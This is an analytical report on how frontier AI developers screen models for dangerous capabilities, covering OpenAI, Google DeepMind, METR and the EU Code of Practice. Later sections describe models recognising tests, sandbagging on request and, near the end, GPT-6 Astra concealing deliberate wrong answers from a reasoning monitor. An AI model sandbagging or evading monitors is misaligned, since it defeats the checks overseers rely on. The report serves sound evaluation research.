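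The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much contamination had inflated the first score. The original test gives credit for partial progress and combines the results of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success. The newer flaws may also be harder. Because 20 flaws are a small sample, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 60%, assuming those flaws are typical.

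During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which the score doesn't capture. This is much closer to the definition of Critical capability than any score on known flaws. Staff learned of it by examining what the model had done.

A new test goes out of date quickly. The next model's training data may include the flaws published in summer 2026, in which case OpenAI will need another set. Keeping the material private, as the makers of SRE-Bench did, protects against contamination but not saturation. The first time OpenAI reported SRE-Bench results, Astra solved 99.2% of the puzzles, counting the best of four attempts. OpenAI had already retired two tests it once used to identify High capability in cybersecurity, because models had saturated them.

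The system card gives an indicative threshold for each biology test but none for the cybersecurity tests. The group that found Astra to be Critical, the most serious finding OpenAI had yet made, seems to have relied on the whole body of evidence rather than on a cut-off that outsiders could check.

### What the experts added

OpenAI's security experts tested Astra on current, widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. People usually do both in this kind of research, which makes it hard to tell how much the model could have done alone.

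Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to try that version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and gained full control of it within 12 hours.

The expert stage therefore directly tested the ability named in the threshold. It also caught a false positive, since an automated grader would probably have accepted the first break-in. Its weakness is limited breadth, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes only these two targets in any detail.

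*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main set, which used real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Some of the successes involved previously unknown flaws in phones and databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Astra also broke into a browser, but with one of the browser's main protections switched off.

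The two findings can be partly reconciled. OpenAI gave Astra many helpers and up to 41 hours on one target, so greater effort may explain part of the difference. One verified success also proves that a model has an ability, even if other tests fail, because those testers may not have brought the ability out. Two clinicians who disagree about an autism diagnosis have no comparable proof. Irregular's results do weaken the claim that Astra could defeat *many* such systems, but OpenAI had good reason to err towards Critical, given the harm that missing a dangerous ability could cause.

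Irregular's figures also show that dangerous abilities are hard to rank on a single scale. The company sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 39% of the hard ones and only 30% of the medium ones. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, 17% to 14%. Bova and colleagues' formula for detection rates, in the first section, assumes that a model fails every test above its level. These results don't fit that assumption, at least when the tests are ranked by predicted difficulty.

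### Five crossings and no misses

OpenAI says it invests in tests that give "high precision and high recall" indications of whether a model has crossed a threshold. In screening terms, precision is positive predictive value and recall is sensitivity. These are sensible aims, but there are too few dangerous models to show whether any developer has achieved them.

Suppose five models have truly crossed a threshold and the automated tests flagged all five. The measured sensitivity is 100%. To see how much confidence this deserves, let m be the chance that the tests miss a model that has crossed. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all five is (1 − m)⁵. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

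(1 − m)⁵ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 1 − 0.549 = 0.451

A screen that misses 45% of dangerous models would still catch five out of five one time in 20, so the five successes can't rule out a sensitivity as low as 55%. The upper bound on the miss rate falls slowly as successes accumulate.

| True crossings, all flagged | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
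| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A developer would need 59 crossings without a miss to claim, at this level of confidence, that its tests catch at least 95% of dangerous models. One miss among five crossings would raise the upper bound from 45% to 66%. Prior knowledge can narrow the range, but not by much unless it is strong. Assuming at the start that every miss rate is equally likely would lower the upper bound only from 45% to 39%.

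OpenAI has fewer than five clear cases. By its own ratings, its models have reached a new level four times: High in biology, High and then Critical in cybersecurity, and High in self-improvement. The biology rating was a precaution, so that model may not have actually reached High. Counting later models at the same level would add little, because the calculation assumes that cases are independent, and a model closely related to GPT-6 Astra is likely to pass or fail the same tests for the same reasons.

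Precision is just as uncertain. If the tests flagged eight models and five of them had crossed the threshold, precision would be 63%, but the true figure could plausibly lie between 24% and 91%. The Toronto study's estimate of the Infant Toddler Checklist's sensitivity had a wide range even with 38 cases.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows about every crossing, which isn't true if only flagged models get deep dives. Sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it can under real conditions, could hide a crossing from both stages.

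Deep dives on models that passed would help, but the same limit applies. If experts examined ten such models and found none of them dangerous, up to 26% of the models that pass could still be dangerous. Developers could pool their cases, although they use different tests and define their thresholds differently. They could also check their tests against easier abilities that dozens of models have acquired, and hope that the accuracy carries over to more dangerous ones. For now, screens for dangerous capabilities have too few recorded successes to provide strong evidence of high sensitivity, so any claim of it rests mainly on the quality of the tests and the judgement of the people who run them.

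### Outside evaluators

Independent checks matter more when a developer can't prove that its tests are accurate. The framework largely lets OpenAI decide whether to have them. OpenAI works with outside testers if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the testers' role as confirming or adding to the evidence for OpenAI's safety claims.

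Time for testing is often short. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The institute also examined whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring, but had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model carries out long tasks on its own.

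SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a full timetable for a later model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model was released on 17 November. Although the review was short, it led to a change in the model. An early version, tested without the separate safety filters, rarely refused requests for help getting around the checks meant to stop people obtaining dangerous genetic material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a version that refused all such requests.

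Evaluators also need the developer's permission to publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, which outsiders seldom see, and to a version without the usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account. Readers can't know what METR would have written if it hadn't needed that approval.

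Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing just before release also comes too late to prevent incidents during development, such as the Hugging Face incident. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar case, and recommends that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

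OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will do this on a trial basis: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are narrower than GovAI's proposal:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will look for attempts by models to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo may explain publicly what restrictions it worked under.
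- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on site, of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the pilots fall short of that pledge.

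The pilots also concern how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. None of the published plans includes deep dives on models that passed the capability tests, which an outsider would need in order to look for capabilities the tests missed. Transluce's review comes closest, since it will check whether a set of internal tests measures what OpenAI thinks it does.

### Current practice and the promised rewrite

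OpenAI still rates models by the 2025 levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers the larger GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. For each kind of danger, it separates the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached a threshold from "additional informational assessments". This is an improvement for outside readers, who can see which results bear on the decision. It also makes it harder for a company to choose the most convenient test after seeing the scores, provided the company sorts the tests beforehand.

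According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is High in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was below that level 75 days earlier. It scored 78% on one test of finding real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which was short of the indicative threshold.

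The framework is overdue for revision. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical, and said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had not made the update when Astra arrived. OpenAI paused part of the work, let the rest continue under stricter controls and worked out the safeguards over the following weeks. It had set the capability threshold in advance, as a good screening programme should, but had not settled what to do when a model crossed it.

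In its 18 August post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a rewrite. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, but OpenAI has published parts of its thinking. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and says OpenAI is working on a framework to require this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

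In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union. The company said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

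## Deciding when to test again: Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the EU's trigger points

Paediatricians can screen at fixed ages because a child's age is a fair guide to which skills should have appeared, but AI models have no equivalent guide. A developer saves many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and often keeps improving the model after release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats all these versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A model tested in March could therefore be much more capable by June and still count as the same model.

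Developers can decide when to retest a model by the time since its last full test, the computation they have added since then, or the improvement in its test scores, rather than by age. Anthropic's old rule, for instance, combined a fourfold gain in effective compute with a six-month limit.

Deciding when to repeat the expert assessment is harder than deciding when to repeat the quick automated tests, which software can run on every checkpoint. Frequent testing produces more false alarms, though, and each flag takes up experts' time. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless checkpoints and its errors are independent, a developer who tests 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Checkpoints of one model probably share errors, which would lower that figure.

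### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way if it had no safeguards. Staff test for these capabilities with "early warning evaluations" that focus on specific threats. They try to give the model the tools and extra computation that people are likely to use with it.

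For each critical level, the company also sets a lower alert threshold. The gap between the two is the safety buffer, which has to be at least as large as the progress models could make before the next full assessment.

Suppose staff can score models on a single scale, with the critical level at 100 and the alert threshold at 70, and models gain 20 points between assessments. A model at 69 triggers no alert, but it will only be at 89 by the next assessment. If models start to gain 40 points in the same time, it could reach 109 and pass the critical level without triggering an alert. The company would then have to test twice as often or lower the alert threshold to 60. Google DeepMind allows for both remedies if the rate of progress makes the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level too small.

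Like the safety buffer, the ASQ-3's monitoring zone lies next to a cut-off, but the zone is for children who are slightly behind now, whereas the buffer allows for future growth in a model's capabilities.

Google DeepMind can base an alert threshold on test scores, experts' views or other information. For its critical levels on AI research, it can use its own records of how fast its research is moving, because it considers outsiders unlikely to put much more effort into using AI for such research than Google does.

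### From a fixed interval to a judgement

In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of finetuning progress. Version 3.1, from April 2026 and still the latest on Google DeepMind's safety page in July, contains no fixed interval.

Staff now carry out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers. For later versions, they first check whether the model has changed enough to need another. They usually do this after a round of post-training, the further training that follows the main run, by looking at the model's origin, size and scores on general tests. They may also run a light version of the early warning evaluations. Another full assessment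 is due only if both of these conditions hold:

- The new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- Google DeepMind believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

The second condition saves work when a model has only improved at a task such as translation. But staff have to judge whether a gain might be dangerous before they have run the full tests for danger.

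When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, usually centred on safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but outsiders need to know where it was and why it moved to judge the change.

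*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the company's new "tracked" levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe, but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else. Other developers have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Phrases such as "as appropriate" made it hard to tell what a company would do, or whether it had done what it promised.

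### What happened after Gemini 3 Pro's alert

Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity in November 2025. A model reaches the critical level in that field when it can help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. To make this definition concrete, Google DeepMind had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each phase of an attack had cost and how much of the work AI could foreseeably take over.

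Staff then tested the model on challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. It judged the model acceptable for release and kept its cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

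The two scores are weak evidence of how much of the buffer was left. The older set was nearly saturated, and a model with a fair amount of ability could still score zero on the newer one. A model that could solve 20% of challenges like those in the newer set would fail all 13 about one time in 18.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered this alert before Gemini 3 Pro did, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an annotated copy of a Google document, shows that the next model did too. Google DeepMind found that none of the four had reached the critical level. Alerting too early is safer than alerting too late, but an alert that model after model triggers no longer helps staff decide when to look more closely.

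Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. In such cases, the company adds safeguards as though the model had reached that level. This precaution covers doubt about the tests, so it is separate from the safety buffer, which covers the time between them. After further analysis, the company concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level.

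Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, didn't reach even the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning and its score on the virology troubleshooting test showed no significant change. In September 2025, between the two models, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to assess the additional harm a model might do in the real world. Before that, it had looked mainly at what the model could do.

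The new method may well be better, since high scores on the question sets led to little in the laboratory. But nobody can compare its result with the old method's to tell whether the danger rose or fell. A paediatrician who switched questionnaires between a child's 18-month and 30-month screens would have the same problem.

### The EU's trigger points

European law now pushes developers towards a two-stage arrangement. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones). A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). SaferAI's researchers explain that a signatory must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

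Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories run lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They describe and justify these trigger points in their frameworks. A trigger point can depend on time, training computation, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation the model uses to answer, or which tools it can use. Worrying results or a serious incident should lead to a broader or deeper assessment.

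The company must complete a full risk assessment before it places the model on the EU market, whatever the lighter tests found. The company must repeat it if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. It must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

This list of triggers covers changes that a rule based on training computation would miss, such as new tools. But the Code lets each company set the numbers. A company could choose a trigger that is rarely met, and the AI Office would have to notice this from the written justification.

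The Code also lets a company skip some requirements, including evaluation by outsiders, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already had a full assessment. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The benchmarks then act as a first-stage screen, so the safety of skipping those requirements depends on how well the benchmarks detect added risk. A saturated benchmark would offer little protection, because both models would score near the maximum even if one were more capable.

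The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable lawmakers adopted, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties another way.

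In its May 2026 document on its legal duties, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may find better methods later. It also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. Staff could use such a list to decide when to test again. For example, if a company had accepted a biological risk partly because its model couldn't operate laboratory robots, it should reopen the assessment when someone connects the model to one.

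A California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks. SaferAI's researchers note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could check whether a company kept a promise to retest after every fourfold gain, but it would be much harder to show that a company broke a promise to retest "as appropriate".

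### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

A developer whose models are far behind the leaders may not need expert assessments yet. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a policy with blanks to fill in, gives such a developer a cheap way to find out. The developer treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as three things are true:

- The model scores below a set level on every general test, in areas such as mathematics and programming.
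- It also scores below a set level on every cheap test in a worrying field, such as laboratory procedures or software flaws.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the cut-off levels blank but gives scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory procedures, the average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 model 33% and the older GPT-4o 20%. METR wants the cut-off well below all of these. A model flagged at a cut-off of 10%, for instance, would still have to double its score to match GPT-4o.

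A single high score is enough to send a model to the expert stage. METR made the rule this strict because simple tests are only rough proxies for dangerous abilities. The developer also estimates how much more training computation its models would need to cross a cut-off, and shares this estimate with an outside auditor every three to six months.

Once a model has crossed the threshold, the developer gives it a full evaluation. After that, the developer runs another full evaluation whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Before training a leading model further, the developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next round of training won't produce a dangerous ability for which it lacks safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case.

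METR asks developers to publish two scores for each dangerous ability. A model below the lower score almost certainly lacks the ability, and the higher score is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. The range between them serves much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's safety buffer, except that outsiders can see how wide it is.

METR uses the leading models of early 2024 as its example of the frontier. A developer that adopts the template today would be safer keeping that fixed level than substituting the current leaders, which would let a much more capable model count as "behind". A model doesn't become less able to help a weapon-maker because others have overtaken it. One counterargument, which Google DeepMind uses when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, is that another model adds little danger if equally capable ones with weak safeguards are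 already public. That may justify releasing a model, but it isn't a reason to skip the test.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for leading developers, has sections on evaluation standards, monitoring after release and independent assessors.

### How long a test result lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of k is

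12 × log k ÷ log g months

The table gives the result for the fourfold gain in METR's template and the sixfold gain in Google DeepMind's original rule. It also shows how much models would gain over a six-month interval and over an eight-month laboratory trial. Active Site's trial took just under eight months from start to results.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a fourfold gain | Time to a sixfold gain | Gain in six months | Gain in eight months |
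|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Hundredfold | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 10-fold | 22-fold |
| Thousandfold | 2.4 months | 3.1 months | 32-fold | 100-fold |

If growth is tenfold a year, testing every six months is slightly stricter than testing after each fourfold increase. But a developer that tested only every six months would let models grow tenfold between tests if growth were hundredfold a year.

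The buffer must also cover the time an assessment takes. If tests are six months apart and each takes a month to complete, the buffer must be at least 3.8-fold at tenfold growth and nearly 15-fold at hundredfold growth. A developer can respond by testing more often, but with a month-long full assessment every three and a half months, the experts spend more than a quarter of the year on routine retests.

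Growth may already have sped up this much at one company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Doubling the speed of compounding growth squares the yearly factor, so tenfold yearly growth becomes hundredfold, and the time to a fourfold gain falls from 7.2 months to 3.6.

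The conversion is rough because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, not effective compute, and dangerous abilities may improve at a different rate. The estimate also doesn't apply to every developer. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research, although some components were automated with humans still involved.

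The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes performance in some areas as doubling every eight months. At that pace, performance would improve 1.7-fold in six months, or 2.8-fold if the pace doubled. A buffer large enough for the slower pace could be too small for the faster one, even if the tests, threshold and schedule stayed the same.

One of Google DeepMind's critical levels makes this problem worse. A model reaches it when people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. That acceleration shortens the time for which every other test result stays valid, so the company would have to test more often in biology and cybersecurity too, starting as soon as it saw the acceleration and preferably before.

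### What each trigger misses

Testing on a fixed schedule is easy to check, and it picks up changes that happen outside the company, such as a tool that someone else has built. But it ignores how fast a model is improving, so staff may spend weeks testing a model that has hardly changed and test a much more capable one months too late.

Triggers based on training computation adjust to the pace of training but can miss changes in performance afterwards. CSIS points out that a model's performance varies substantially with the prompts, tools, time and skill of the people using it. METR's template cites a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have.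 Finetuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

By that estimate, a single good technique can add more than the fourfold gain that triggers a new test. A developer that measures effective compute by test scores could catch the gain only if staff repeat the tests with the new technique. Extra computation at the time of use causes a similar problem. If OpenAI's experts had given GPT-6 Astra an hour and no helpers for its attack on the browser, they might have found nothing.

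Rules based on measured ability track the danger most directly and cover gains from any source, but they depend on the choice of tests. Scores on general benchmarks can rise slowly while one narrow skill improves quickly, and scores on saturated benchmarks can't rise at all. The UK institute found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. An average over many fields might have hidden even a change that large.

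Each trigger can miss changes that the others catch, so it makes sense to retest when any one of them is met. METR's template does this with computation and calendar time, and the EU's Code allows for all three triggers. This approach requires more assessments, some of which will prove unnecessary.

Even a combination can trigger testing too late, because a trigger fires after a model has improved. If one training run produces a twentyfold gain, the model may be past the buffer before anyone tests it. Staff can reduce this risk by testing checkpoints during the run. They can also try to predict the result before the run starts, as METR's safety case requires.

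### Forecasting from smaller models and checkpoints

To forecast a score, a developer trains several small models in the same way as the planned large one, tests them and extends the trend. Suppose three models, each trained with four times as much computation as the last, solve 10%, 20% and 34% of a set of problems. Because a percentage can't rise past 100, the developer converts the scores to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which are about −2.2, −1.4 and −0.7. These rise by roughly 0.77 at each step, so the next model should reach about 0.1, or a score of 53%. If the alert threshold is 50%, the developer should prepare safeguards before training that model.

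Such forecasts can work well for broad measures. According to its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems.

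Individual tasks were less predictable. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group of those programming problems. On a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A developer extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse.

Some jumps come from the way researchers score a test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), and found that many sudden gains became gradual when they gave credit for partly correct answers. The arithmetic is simple. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p²⁰:

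| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

A developer that records only completed tasks sees almost no progress until the model is quite reliable, and then a steep rise. Scoring each step shows progress more smoothly and gives an earlier warning, but the danger still rises steeply because an attacker needs the whole task to succeed. A small gain in reliability near the end of the table can therefore matter more than a large one at the start, and the safety buffer has to be wide enough to allow for that.

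Small models are also poor predictors of what post-training and tools will add, since developers often work those out only after the large model exists. A late checkpoint of the same model is closer to the finished product. Google DeepMind ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and judged from general tests that the final version had not changed materially. It then ran a limited set of further tests on the final version and found no reason to repeat the full assessment. The outside testers also tested an earlier version. This approach is reasonable when two versions are similar, but a limited retest can miss a new ability that the full set would have found.

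For laboratory evidence, the company had to rely on results from an older model. It considered preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories in which novices used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models. Such results can show roughly how written answers translate into physical work, but not that a more capable successor would give as little help.

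## When a model scores below its real ability

A tired or shy toddler may do badly on a developmental test, but a low score gets the child flagged, so a specialist will probably take another look. A test for dangerous capabilities flags high scores instead. Anything that makes a model score below its real ability therefore makes it look safer, and experts may never examine it.

### Weak elicitation

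The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does on a test and what it can do with better prompts, tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability means little unless the testers report how they elicited that ability. Without that information, the claim describes only how the model performed in a particular test set-up.

Even the wording of a question can make a model score below its real ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

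Earlier researchers asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, then tested their choices on separate transcripts. The fixed set understated ability by up to 0.08, or 16% of the range between guessing and a perfect score, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Testers who use one fixed set can't know in advance which models they will underrate.

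Testers also need to show that they tried as hard as a real attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer half marks on this point. The developer lists prompting, finetuning and tools as methods, but offers no evidence that these match what an attacker would do. Its policy also describes elicitation as part of the in-depth stage, which follows the preliminary tests. If the preliminary tests use weaker methods, a dangerous model can pass them and never reach the in-depth stage.

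### One success in fifty tries

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task. If attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A tester who gives it one attempt at each of 20 such tasks would see no successes 36% of the time.

A model can also average 5% by always succeeding on 5% of the tasks and always failing the rest because it lacks some necessary knowledge. More attempts wouldn't help that model.

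| Attempts at each task | Tasks solved at least once, if every task has a 5% chance | Tasks solved at least once, if 5% of tasks are easy and the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |

A screen for dangerous ability should record a model's best result on each task as well as its average, because an attacker who wants to break into a computer needs only one method that works and can usually tell at once whether a method has worked.

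The best result from many tries is a poor measure of a model's ability when the model can succeed by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within ten tries 94% of the time. The best result also overstates the danger when each failure causes a serious setback. A novice who ruins a batch of cells loses days of work and may not know which step went wrong, so 50 attempts at a laboratory procedure are far less realistic than 50 attempts to break into a program.

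### Can a model recognise a test?

Better methods and more attempts help only if the model performs as well as it can. It might not if it detects that it is being tested and responds differently than it would in real use.

Li and colleagues tested how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a set of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. They also had to take their examples of real use from public sources, which may not resemble a company's private traffic.

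A model's written reasoning gives evidence of what it notices without being asked. OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These rates may underestimate how often the models notice a test, since a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

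A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds, across 37 open models, that a model's ability to detect a test can differ substantially from its tendency to change its behavior in one. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between conditions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed much more test awareness in its written output than earlier models did, but found "only modest behavioral effects".

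*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its expressions of test awareness. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Such results make good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

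Most of this evidence concerns behaviour, such as whether a model deceives a user, and much less of it concerns whether recognising a test lowers capability scores. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, which is mildly reassuring for a capability screen. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that some prompts that draw attention to the test can greatly lower scores in older models, though the effect varies widely between models and tasks. The researchers searched for prompts that would have this effect, so the results do not show how often it happens.

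A model that recognizes a test can also score above its real ability. Li and colleagues note that it may use that knowledge to cheat.

### Sandbagging on request

OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging by telling GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

The same 16-point drop would matter more on some biology tests than on others. Astra's 55.8% on the virology questions would fall to about 40%, still well above OpenAI's 31% cut-off. Its 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench would fall to about 32.5%, below the cut-off of 36.4%. Sandbagging is therefore most dangerous when a model's real score is only slightly above the cut-off.

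OpenAI then had another model read Astra's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately answered wrong. It caught nearly all of those from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra had information about the monitor but no instruction to avoid detection, OpenAI saw no attempt to conceal the deliberate failures.

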